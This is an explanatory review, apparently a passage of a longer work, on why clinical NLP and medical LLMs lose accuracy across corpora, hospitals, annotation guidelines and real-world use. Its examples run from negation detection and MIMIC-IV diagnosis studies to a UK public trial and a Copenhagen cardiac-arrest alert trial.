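Results like this led many researchers to consider negation solved. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) tested that belief on four corpora in *Negation's Not Solved*. The 2010 i2b2 corpus consists mostly of discharge summaries. SHARP combines radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic with breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle. MiPACQ combines Mayo notes with online encyclopedia articles and physicians' questions. The NegEx Test Set contains sentences from 120 University of Pittsburgh reports.

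People had already marked the medical terms in all four, so a system only had to decide whether each term was negated. The researchers ran the NegEx rules unchanged. They also trained a statistical classifier that uses the words around a term, a list of negating words and the grammar of the sentence. These are the F1 scores, with home scores marked:

| | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
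| NegEx rules, unchanged | 0.623 | 0.821 | 0.713 | 0.953 |
| Trained on SHARP | 0.935 (home) | 0.807 | 0.612 | 0.873 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 0.747 | 0.936 (home) | 0.719 | 0.954 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.736 (home) | 0.593 |
| Trained on NegEx Test Set | 0.586 | 0.811 | 0.706 | – |
| Trained on the three other corpora | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.699 |

The rules did best on the Pittsburgh sentences, which came from reports much like those the developers had used to refine the rules. They scored 13 to 33 points lower on the other corpora.

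The trained classifier also scored lower when its training and test notes came from different corpora. On SHARP, models trained on one outside corpus scored between 0.586 and 0.747, against 0.935 for the model trained on SHARP itself. The size of that gap is uncertain because SHARP's test notes contain only 48 negated terms, so each miss lowers sensitivity by about two points. The i2b2 test notes contain 3,609 negated terms and give a firmer estimate. The model trained on i2b2 scored 0.936 on them, and models trained on a single outside corpus scored 0.807 to 0.826.

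On MiPACQ, the i2b2 model scored 0.719 and the model trained on MiPACQ's own notes scored 0.736, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the i2b2 model's shortfall therefore came from the corpus itself, perhaps because it mixes such different kinds of text. Without the MiPACQ model's score for comparison, the shortfall could be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

Where the notes came from did not predict the results either. Mayo supplied text to both SHARP and MiPACQ, yet the model trained on SHARP had the lowest score of all on MiPACQ. Pittsburgh supplied notes to both i2b2 and the NegEx Test Set. The model trained on i2b2 did extremely well on the NegEx sentences, but the model trained on those sentences scored 0.811 on i2b2, no better than the models trained on other outside corpora.

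Adding more outside data helped only sometimes. Training on all three outside corpora gave the best outside score on SHARP, 0.790, but only 0.699 on the NegEx Test Set, far below the 0.954 from training on i2b2 alone. Wu and colleagues also trained the classifier on random portions of the i2b2 training notes, from 10% to 100%. Accuracy on i2b2's own test notes was still rising slightly at 100%, but on SHARP and MiPACQ it levelled off at about 20%, or roughly 500 negated terms. Labelling more i2b2 notes would therefore have done little for the other two corpora. The researchers concluded that labelling notes from the target corpus was the most reliable remedy.

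### When the labels answer a different question

The four corpora differ in their annotation guidelines as well as their notes. Annotators for i2b2 mark a problem as negated if the note's author meant that it was absent, so "afebrile" (without fever) counts as negated. The other three guidelines require a separate negating word, such as "no", so "afebrile" does not count. If a model trained on SHARP leaves "afebrile" unnegated, it matches its training labels, but the answer counts as an error against the i2b2 labels. Part of a measured drop in accuracy can therefore come from differences between the guidelines.

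"Afebrile" made up 124 of the 3,609 negated terms in the i2b2 notes. Together with other single terms with built-in negation, such as "NAD" for "no acute distress", the total was 299, or 8.3%. A model that missed all of them would lose about eight points of sensitivity and four points of F1. Models trained on one outside corpus scored 11 to 13 points lower on i2b2 than models trained on i2b2 itself, so this difference in the guidelines explains well under half of the gap.

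The guidelines also differ on what to mark. In the NegEx Test Set, a whole statement such as "Right ventricular function is normal" can be one term. Under the i2b2 guideline, annotators mark only medical problems, using full noun phrases that include words like "her". SHARP annotators mostly mark the exact words that match a standard medical vocabulary, and they also mark drugs, procedures and parts of the body.

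Wu and colleagues looked for a single factor to explain the gaps but did not find one. Longer terms were harder in every corpus, but length did not explain which models transferred well. Corpora with similar rules about what to mark did not produce similar results. The most useful clues were similar across corpora, especially the word "no" shortly before the term. SHARP stood out because "denies" rarely appears in it, as radiologists seldom report what a patient told them. Yet MiPACQ was harder to get right than SHARP, even though its clues were closer to those of the other corpora. The researchers couldn't fully isolate the effect of the marking rules because nobody had labelled the same notes under more than one set of them.

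Skeppstedt measured directly, though on a smaller scale, how much the reference standard can matter. She translated NegEx's phrases into Swedish and ran the program on 558 sentences from Stockholm health records that contained at least one of them. The output had a PPV of 75.2% and a sensitivity of 81.9% when scored against physicians' labels, but 69.0% and 89.9% when the same output was scored against the labels of someone without medical training. F1 works out to 0.78 in both cases. In most of the sentences on which the raters disagreed, one of them had found the meaning ambiguous.

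### Finding the problem as well as its status

Differences in labelling reduce accuracy more when a system must find the medical terms itself. In *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction*, Wagholikar, Torii and colleagues (2013) trained the same program on 349 reports from the i2b2 corpus and on 160 Mayo Clinic notes. The program had to mark every phrase that named a medical problem, and a phrase counted as correct only if its first and last words were both right. When trained and tested on the same corpus, the program had an F1 of 0.79 on i2b2 and 0.58 on the Mayo notes. It scored 0.40 when trained on Mayo notes and tested on i2b2, and 0.38 when trained on i2b2 and tested on Mayo notes.

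Many of the errors behind these drops concerned where a phrase begins or ends. When the researchers accepted any overlap with the right phrase, the score for training and testing on Mayo notes rose from 0.58 to 0.82. The i2b2 annotators included articles and possessives, as in "the cough" and "his cancer", while the Mayo annotators left them out. About 11% of the i2b2 phrases began with an article or a similar word. The Mayo annotators also marked "cancer" in "cancer department", which the i2b2 guideline excluded because it did not concern a patient.

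Wagholikar and colleagues then measured how much articles and possessives in the labels affected accuracy. Adding the i2b2 reports to the Mayo training notes lowered the F1 on Mayo notes by 12 points. When a program first stripped these words from the i2b2 labels, which altered 15% of the phrases, the loss was only 6 points. Half of the loss had come from disagreement over whether words like "the" and "his" belong to a medical problem. Such errors would not matter to a hospital that only wants a list of its patients' problems.

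The remaining loss has several possible causes. The i2b2 reports were discharge summaries and progress notes, whereas the Mayo notes were a random selection of many types. Neither corpus recorded the type of each note, so the researchers could not test how note type affected accuracy. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers combined notes from different institutions within the i2b2 corpus, all labelled under one guideline, and accuracy improved. This suggests that mixing hospitals is less of a problem than mixing guidelines, although the two studies also differed in the size and make-up of their corpora.

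### Three specialties in one hospital

Applying one set of labels to different kinds of notes from the same place also limits the labelling problem. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) used 2,955 sentences from the intensive care notes in MIMIC-III, each naming a disease from oncology, cardiology or lung medicine. Two physicians labelled whether the patient had the disease as "yes", "no" or "maybe".

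The researchers fine-tuned SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, on seven combinations of the specialties and tested each version on all seven. They kept the training sets roughly equal in size. Models trained on a single specialty had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on test sentences from that specialty, 0.87 on mixtures that included it, and 0.83 on sentences from other specialties only.

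The averages conceal a lopsided pattern. These are the AUROCs for individual pairs, averaged over the three labels:

| Trained on | Cancer sentences | Heart sentences | Lung sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Heart | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lung | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Much of the loss occurred when models trained on heart or lung sentences were tested on cancer sentences. The cancer model did slightly better on heart sentences than the heart model did. Specialty may not explain this pattern, because the cancer test set came entirely from discharge summaries, while most of the heart and lung sentences came from nursing notes and radiology reports. The experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar specialty from the effect of an unfamiliar type of note.

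Training on more specialties raised the average score on every test set, but most of the gain came from including the specialty used in the test. When that specialty was left out of training, a model trained on the other two scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the better of the models trained on just one of them.

Khambete and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the likely loss before anyone labels the new notes. SciBERT converts each sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents its content. The distance between two sentences with vectors u and v is

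d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers calculated this for every pairing of a training sentence with a test sentence and took the median. The mean of these medians was 0.230 when both sets covered the same specialties, 0.237 when they partly overlapped and 0.245 when they had none in common.

Accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew. For "yes" labels, a 0.01 increase in distance was associated with a drop of about 0.05 in AUROC, and distance accounted for 35% of the variation. For "no" labels it accounted for 30%, and for "maybe" labels almost none. The measure is therefore useful as a warning at best. It also doesn't explain why the results in the table depend on the direction of transfer. The distance was 0.249 from cancer training sentences to heart test sentences and 0.253 in the opposite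 direction, but the AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

### Whether the home score was sound

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that the home score, which all these comparisons rely on, is often not a fair measure of what a model has learned. They borrow a distinction from clinical trials, where a study has internal validity if its result comes from the supposed cause, and external validity if the result also holds for a wider population. For a language model, internal validity means that a high test score comes from the skill the test is meant to measure. A model can do well on an internal test without internal validity, because a random split puts the same accidental patterns into both the training and the test data.

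In one imagined example, a program judges whether customers' emails are satisfied or angry. Half the emails come from a company with better service, and all of those carry its signature. A program that looks only for the signature will score well on held-out emails from the same two companies but be useless anywhere else. Its later failure would look like a problem with the new emails, although the program had never learned to judge satisfaction.

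The evidence comes from research abstracts rather than clinical notes. Researchers fine-tuned BioBERT, a biomedical language model, to detect statements that one protein chemically modifies another. On the test set, 62.5% of its positive predictions were correct. When experts checked 30 of its most confident positive predictions on new abstracts, only 6 were correct.

To find out why, Elangovan and colleagues built a simple decision tree that used little more than common words, how often the two protein names appeared, and how close together they were. The tree agreed modestly with the correct labels in the test set (kappa = 0.55) but more closely with BioBERT's answers (0.73 on the test set and 0.85 on the new abstracts). BioBERT seemed to rely too heavily on these surface patterns.

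This agreement is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove what caused BioBERT's answers, and a simple tree can only reveal patterns that someone thought to look for. They found no clear sign of the same shortcut in a second set of abstracts, about chemicals and proteins. The protein task also had only 139 positive training examples.

Elangovan and colleagues object more broadly to the habit of blaming every failure on "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data unlike the training data. Almost any new text differs from the training text in some way, so the term explains little unless developers first define which texts the model is supposed to handle. The researchers suggest testing with matched pairs, in which a small edit either changes the right answer or leaves it alone, and giving credit only when the model gets both versions right. In their example, a model that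 answers four of six sentences correctly gets only one of three pairs right.

The objection is weaker for negation. The strongest clue in all four of Wu and colleagues' corpora was a nearby "no", which is sensible to learn. But it is a rule of thumb that fails in phrases such as "no change in the tumour".

### Negation with large language models

LLMs change the experiment because a hospital can use one without training it on any corpus. The nearest equivalent to training and testing on the same set of notes is giving the model labelled examples from the set it will be tested on. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks, most based on real clinical records and the rest on online consultations. Of these models, 91 had a higher overall score with five examples than with none. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100. The examples show a model both how the notes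 are worded and what the annotators counted as correct, so some of the gain may come from clarifying the task.

In early 2025, models trained on notes from the i2b2 corpus still had an advantage when tested on that corpus. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, asked models whether a problem was present, absent, possible, hypothetical or someone else's. GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 0.901, compared with 0.962 for a small Llama model fine-tuned on i2b2 training notes. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells the fine-tuned model. They had to disguise the medical terms before sending the notes to GPT-4o, which may have affected its score. Neither figure is directly comparable with the F1 scores from 2014, because the task covers more than negation.

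Smaller models without task-specific training have performed worse. In German emergency medicine, *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* reports that GLiNER, a compact extraction model, and a Mistral model were both unreliable on negation, while a fine-tuned German BERT model did consistently well.

The most recent results come from three branches of Chi Mei Hospital in Taiwan. An earlier study there, *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (Weng, Liu and Chen, 2023), found that a model trained on local radiology reports was more accurate than NegEx. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) then compared such models with LLMs on 1,200 reports. The systems had to decide whether 12 alert words, such as "fracture" and "metastasis",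 appeared in a statement that gave no cause for concern. The best locally trained model had an F1 of 0.985 with 4,200 labelled reports, while GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 with ten labelled examples.

Some LLMs still had trouble with local writing habits. Radiologists at Chi Mei often write a minus sign in brackets before a finding to show that it is absent. GPT-5.3 Chat recognised 97% of the alert words negated by symbols or similar shorthand, but Gemma 4, an open model, recognised only 82%.

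The gap with locally trained models has probably narrowed. In 2014, the classifiers trained on one outside corpus were 11 to 13 points behind on i2b2, whereas GPT-5.3 Chat was about one point behind the best locally trained model. But besides giving GPT-5.3 Chat ten local examples, the study had a radiologist refine its instructions on about 80 of the hospital's reports.

The Chi Mei guideline also has an unusual rule for reports that find no sign of a stroke but suggest an MRI scan to rule out a very recent one. The possible recent stroke counts as negated, because that possibility should not trigger an alert. A hospital with a different alert policy might not label it as negated. Weng and colleagues expect accuracy to vary between institutions but did not test it outside their own hospital group. A closer counterpart to the 2014 experiment would give one LLM the same instructions at several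 hospitals and score it against labels made under a single guideline.

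## Language models tested on prepared cases, then on real records and with real users

Even an LLM not fitted to one hospital's notes can be much less accurate in practice than in testing, because researchers often test medical LLMs on prepared cases. A prepared case is a short, clean account of a patient, written to include every fact the answer depends on. During the test, the model works alone and its answer is final. Many of these cases come from medical licensing exams, which also supply a list of answers to choose from.

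In a hospital, the facts about a patient are spread across many documents, and some aren't known until a doctor orders a test. Patients forget symptoms or describe them vaguely. After an LLM answers, a person still has to decide what to do. Since 2024, several groups have measured how LLMs perform under some of these conditions.

### Diagnosing abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV records

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested whether the kind of model that passes licensing exams could also diagnose real patients. They used the records of 2,400 patients in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database, who had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Every patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas).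 The researchers blanked out mentions of the diagnosis. They also cut the radiology reports down to the findings, because the conclusions often named the disease.

In the main test, each model read the history of the present illness, the doctor's account of the symptoms, and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. It stopped when it was ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In an easier version, the researchers supplied all the relevant results at once. The models were three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. MIMIC's data use rules prevented the researchers from sending records to commercial models such as GPT-4.

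| Model | Correct with all results supplied | Correct when requesting results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Each model scored 11 to 13 points lower when it had to request information, but the models did much worse than doctors even when given all the results. In that comparison, which used 80 of the patients, German doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' averages, including those of two medical versions of Llama 2, were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'.

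Some of the failures were basic. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, although the normal range was printed beside each one. Extra information could also make the models less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 percentage points higher with only the history and radiology reports than with all the available information. Presenting the same results in a different order changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. Exam questions don't reveal such weaknesses because the relevant facts are already selected and sensibly ordered.

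Newer models have recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested two newer open models on the same 2,400 patients with the original scoring method. Qwen-3.5 diagnosed 83.8% correctly and GLM-4.5-Air 81.2%, compared with 70.5% for Gemma-3, the best earlier result for an open model. Some of the gain may have come from the software around the model, because the set-up had also changed. As well as requesting results, the model now questioned a simulated patient, a second LLM that answered from the patient's recorded history.

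The software around a model may matter a good deal, because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also did well in a similar set-up. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) prepared 574 MIMIC-IV emergency cases of the four abdominal diseases and four others, largely by Hager and colleagues' method. They gave GPT-4o tools for ordering tests and treatments, and a second model, o1-preview, to help it plan. The system diagnosed 88.9% of the cases correctly. On 311 of them, it was correct in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who questioned the same simulated patients and could order the same tests.

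This is a strong result for diagnosis from records, but the comparison left out some of the difficulties of an emergency department. Reviewers had removed 26 of 600 cases because the records lacked information needed for a diagnosis. The physicians were German and worked on American cases through a research interface. The simulated patients were also unusually orderly, giving consistent answers 99.4% of the time when the researchers rephrased a question. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real patients leave things out and contradict themselves.

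Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable patient accounts. For 551 MIMIC-IV patients across seven diseases, they removed the history from the simulated patient's instructions, so it made up symptoms. GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, although it could still order every test. Few real patients would be that misleading, so an ordinary vague history would probably reduce accuracy by less than 20 points. For pneumonia, the probability the model assigned to its own answer rose as accuracy fell, so a doctor could not have used that probability to detect the problem. Agreement between five repeated runs was a better guide because it dropped sharply along with accuracy.

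Results on records from the same Boston hospital also vary by task. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 found 97.4% of diagnoses in a subset of MIMIC-IV. Another LLM judged the answers, and the researchers had excluded diagnoses that nobody could infer from the data supplied. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025) found that no model tested, including OpenAI's o3, was accurate enough for clinical use without further adaptation, either in assigning medical codes or in estimating the risk of readmission.

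### Emergency summaries in San Francisco and chart review in Calgary

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers summaries that GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for 100 randomly chosen adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's were free of errors. About 10% of GPT-4's summaries misstated something in the record, 42% contained invented details, and 47% left out relevant clinical information.

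Most of the errors were minor. On a harm scale that ran up to 7, they averaged 0.57, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. Counting error-free summaries is a strict test, since a summary fails if it misses a single detail. The kinds of error still matter to anyone who has to check a draft, as users of AI scribes do. Inventions and misstatements were most common in the plan, which sets out what should happen next, and a careful clinician might notice those. Omissions were mostly from the history and physical examination, and a reader can find them only by going back to the record.

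In Calgary, Martin and colleagues scored their open models against a human chart review of 10,659 adults admitted between 2017 and 2022. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a PPV of 0.4, so for every 100 conditions it listed correctly, it would list 150 that the patients did not have. Counting cases from its output would give about 2.4 times the true number. Accuracy also varied widely between conditions, and each model was weak on different ones, so a good average does not guarantee accuracy on the particular condition a hospital needs.

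Neither study included a test of the same task on prepared cases, so they don't measure a fall in accuracy. They do show that a model can be unreliable on ordinary hospital notes even when it was never fitted to notes from another hospital.

### A randomised trial with members of the public

People who ask an LLM for medical advice at home usually have no medical training, and they choose which facts to give it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

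Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might reasonably suggest. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they based their choice on.

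The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
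|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using an LLM | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group named relevant conditions more often than any of the groups with an LLM. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing an action, and people in all of them tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

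The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

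Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Standard tests did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the scenarios. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants. This is a reason for caution about other studies with simulated patients, including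 those by Zhang and colleagues and Ferber and colleagues, although their simulated patients only answered questions and did not make the final decision.

The participants were not ill, and fear or pain could make real patients more careful or less careful. Naming a condition is also harder than what most patients have to do, since someone who goes to hospital in time does not need to know what is wrong. Accuracy fell much less for choosing what action to take, from an average of 56.3% for the models alone to somewhat under 44.2% for people using them.

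### How 95% became 34%

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between the test and real use had contributed to the loss. They express the gap as a sum:

R_D − R_B = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

R_B is the model's performance on the benchmark, and R_D is its performance in use. Each Γ is the change from dropping one assumption, such as that a doctor writes the question. Raman and colleagues started with the doctors' scenarios and dropped the assumptions one by one, each time measuring how often the answer included a relevant condition.

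| Who writes and who decides | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the full case, the model answers | 95% | |
| Participants write one message, the model answers | 83% | 12 |
| Participants and model hold a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Participants give the final answer | 34% | 30 |

A developer could detect the first two losses, 31 points in all, by testing the model on patients' own messages and on whole conversations. The last 30 points are lost only when people make the decision, so better test questions can't reveal them. Raman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks could close only about half the gap, and they propose a form for recording a test's assumptions and a way to check them in stages.

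The split depends on the order in which the assumptions are dropped. In the original order, participants kept about 53% of what the conversations had achieved (34 out of 64). If the first change had instead been to let people make the decision after seeing the model's answers to the doctors' full cases, and they had still kept 53%, they would have reached about 50%. That would be a loss of 45 points, leaving only 16 points for wording and conversation. Neither order is the correct one, because the causes interact: a poor conversation lowers accuracy less if the user would have ignored a good one.

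The 64% is also uncertain. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, an average of about 69%. Using 69%, the loss would be 26 points before the user's decision and 35 after it. These numbers come from one trial with ten scenarios, and they concern naming conditions, where the loss was far larger than for choosing an action. Raman and colleagues offer them as an illustration of the method and do not expect them to hold elsewhere.

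The last 30 points are not simply the users' fault. The models gave them a short list in which two out of three suggestions were wrong, and a clearer answer might have been easier to follow.

Professionals can also like a model's advice without making better decisions, so an evaluation based on their opinions can overstate its benefit. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, *Does LLM assistance improve healthcare delivery?*, in which health workers who test patients for illnesses such as malaria received advice from an LLM. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and they rated the notes written with the LLM's help more favourably, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

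### Patients' phrasing and the text supplied with a question

The 12 points lost when participants wrote the first message could come from missing facts or from the way people write. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the facts constant and change only the style. They had GPT-4o rewrite patients' online questions, exam cases and other short scenarios. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender. Others made the tone more anxious or more colourful (emotional and colloquial). Five models and ten physicians then classified the cases by whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral.

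On the original versions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). With a colourful tone, accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was less accurate on the original versions but never lost more than 4 points.

Because a rewrite may accidentally change the medical meaning, and with it the right answer, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Style alone therefore seems to have a fairly small effect on GPT-4o. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Participants in the UK trial instead underestimated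 the urgency, even when they had consulted an LLM.

The background text a model receives with a question can matter more than its phrasing. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, asked 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology and varied the accompanying text. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. These are the averages for all the models:

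| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Text from a single search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same website | 78.1% | 10.3% |

Filling the model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold gave 74.0% accuracy and took 50% longer. The multi-step search was the most accurate of the realistic options but produced slightly more high-risk errors than the single search, which a hospital would miss if it compared the two on accuracy alone.

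Wind and colleagues attribute 43% of the variation in accuracy to the conditions of use and only 9% to the family of model. These figures overstate how much a hospital could gain by changing the conditions, because two of the six used explanations by clinicians who already knew the right answer, and those two account for most of the spread. Average accuracy in the other four ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%. The 94.1% is best understood as the models' score on a prepared case, in which an expert has already found the relevant facts for them.

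### Whether newer models would remove the loss

Most of the models in these studies are out of date. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the UK trial used models from 2024. Newer models are generally better at diagnosis from records. The best score on the 2,400 abdominal patients by a model that had to request information rose from 55% to 84% in about two years, so the 2024 results no longer describe what LLMs can do with such records.

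It is less convincing for the UK trial, where a large part of the loss arose after the model had made its suggestions. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, and users still named one 53% as often as the model did, they would name one in 53% of cases. That is only a little more than the roughly 47% for people the researchers had not given an LLM.

But that share might not stay at 53%. More people might reach the right answer with a better model, which could prompt users for symptoms they had left out, suggest fewer wrong conditions and state plainly what to do. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit. The higher scores from Zhang and colleagues and Ferber and colleagues don't answer this question, because no real patient took part in either study.

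GPT-4o's results suggest that a stronger model may not be enough. It diagnosed more accurately than board-certified physicians when it could order tests and question a simulated patient who answered consistently. But in the UK trial, members of the public who used it were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who mostly looked things up online.

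## Systems studied in live clinical use

In a live study, software processes real patients' calls or notes as they come in, so researchers can measure its accuracy and see whether staff act on its output. In the UK trial, by contrast, members of the public acted out written scenarios. Good accuracy does not guarantee better care. In Copenhagen, software that listens to emergency calls was as accurate in use as in earlier tests, but its alerts made no measurable difference to what dispatchers did. In New York, a system that predicts readmission lost some accuracy between its first test and live use. Studies of LLM assistants inside patient records often have no earlier score for comparison, so they can't show whether accuracy fell.

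### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander can keep blood moving with chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. Many bystanders need a dispatcher to tell them to start, and dispatchers fail to recognise about a quarter of these arrests during the call. The Danish company Corti built software to help dispatchers recognise them. It transcribes the call as it happens, and a classifier uses everything said so far to estimate how likely a cardiac arrest is, updating the estimate every second.

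*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a machine-learning model on 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency line in 2014, including 918 for cardiac arrests confirmed by a national registry. The test used cross-validation, so the training and test calls came from the same year and dispatch centre. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports on the same model in live use from September 2018 to December 2019, when it processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 for confirmed cardiac arrests.

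| | Calls from 2014 | Live calls |
|---|---|---|
| Software: sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Software: specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Software: PPV | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Dispatchers: sensitivity | 72.5% | 77.5% |

The software was therefore just as good at telling arrests from other calls four to five years later. The small drop in PPV is consistent with this, because arrests fell from 0.85% of calls in 2014 to 0.66% in the live period. At the 2014 prevalence, the live sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 22%. Because the result covers only one dispatch centre, it is not evidence that the software would work in another city.

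During the live period, the researchers also ran a randomised trial of the alerts. Whenever the software flagged an eligible call, a computer randomly selected whether to show the dispatcher an alert. In the control group, the software recorded the alert without displaying it. Most of the 5,242 calls in the trial were false alarms. After excluding those and a few other kinds of call, such as repeat calls about the same incident, the researchers compared 654 confirmed arrests.

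Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of the calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without, also not a clear difference.

The trial had less room to show a benefit than the 2014 results suggest. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and the arrests in these calls were also easier for dispatchers to recognise. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without an alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests in the processed calls. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points, whereas the researchers had planned for a difference of 10 points and a sample of 712 calls. A rough 95% confidence interval for the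 observed difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts could still have a small benefit. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so anything they learned from the alerts could also have improved their performance on calls without one.

Showing dispatchers the alert barely changed how quickly they recognised the arrest. They recognised it an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. In 22 of the 318 calls with an alert, they never recognised the arrest.

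Dispatchers had some reason to distrust the alerts, since 82% were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the software did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers had little basis for telling true alerts from false ones. The trial did not test whether explanations or more training would have changed their response.

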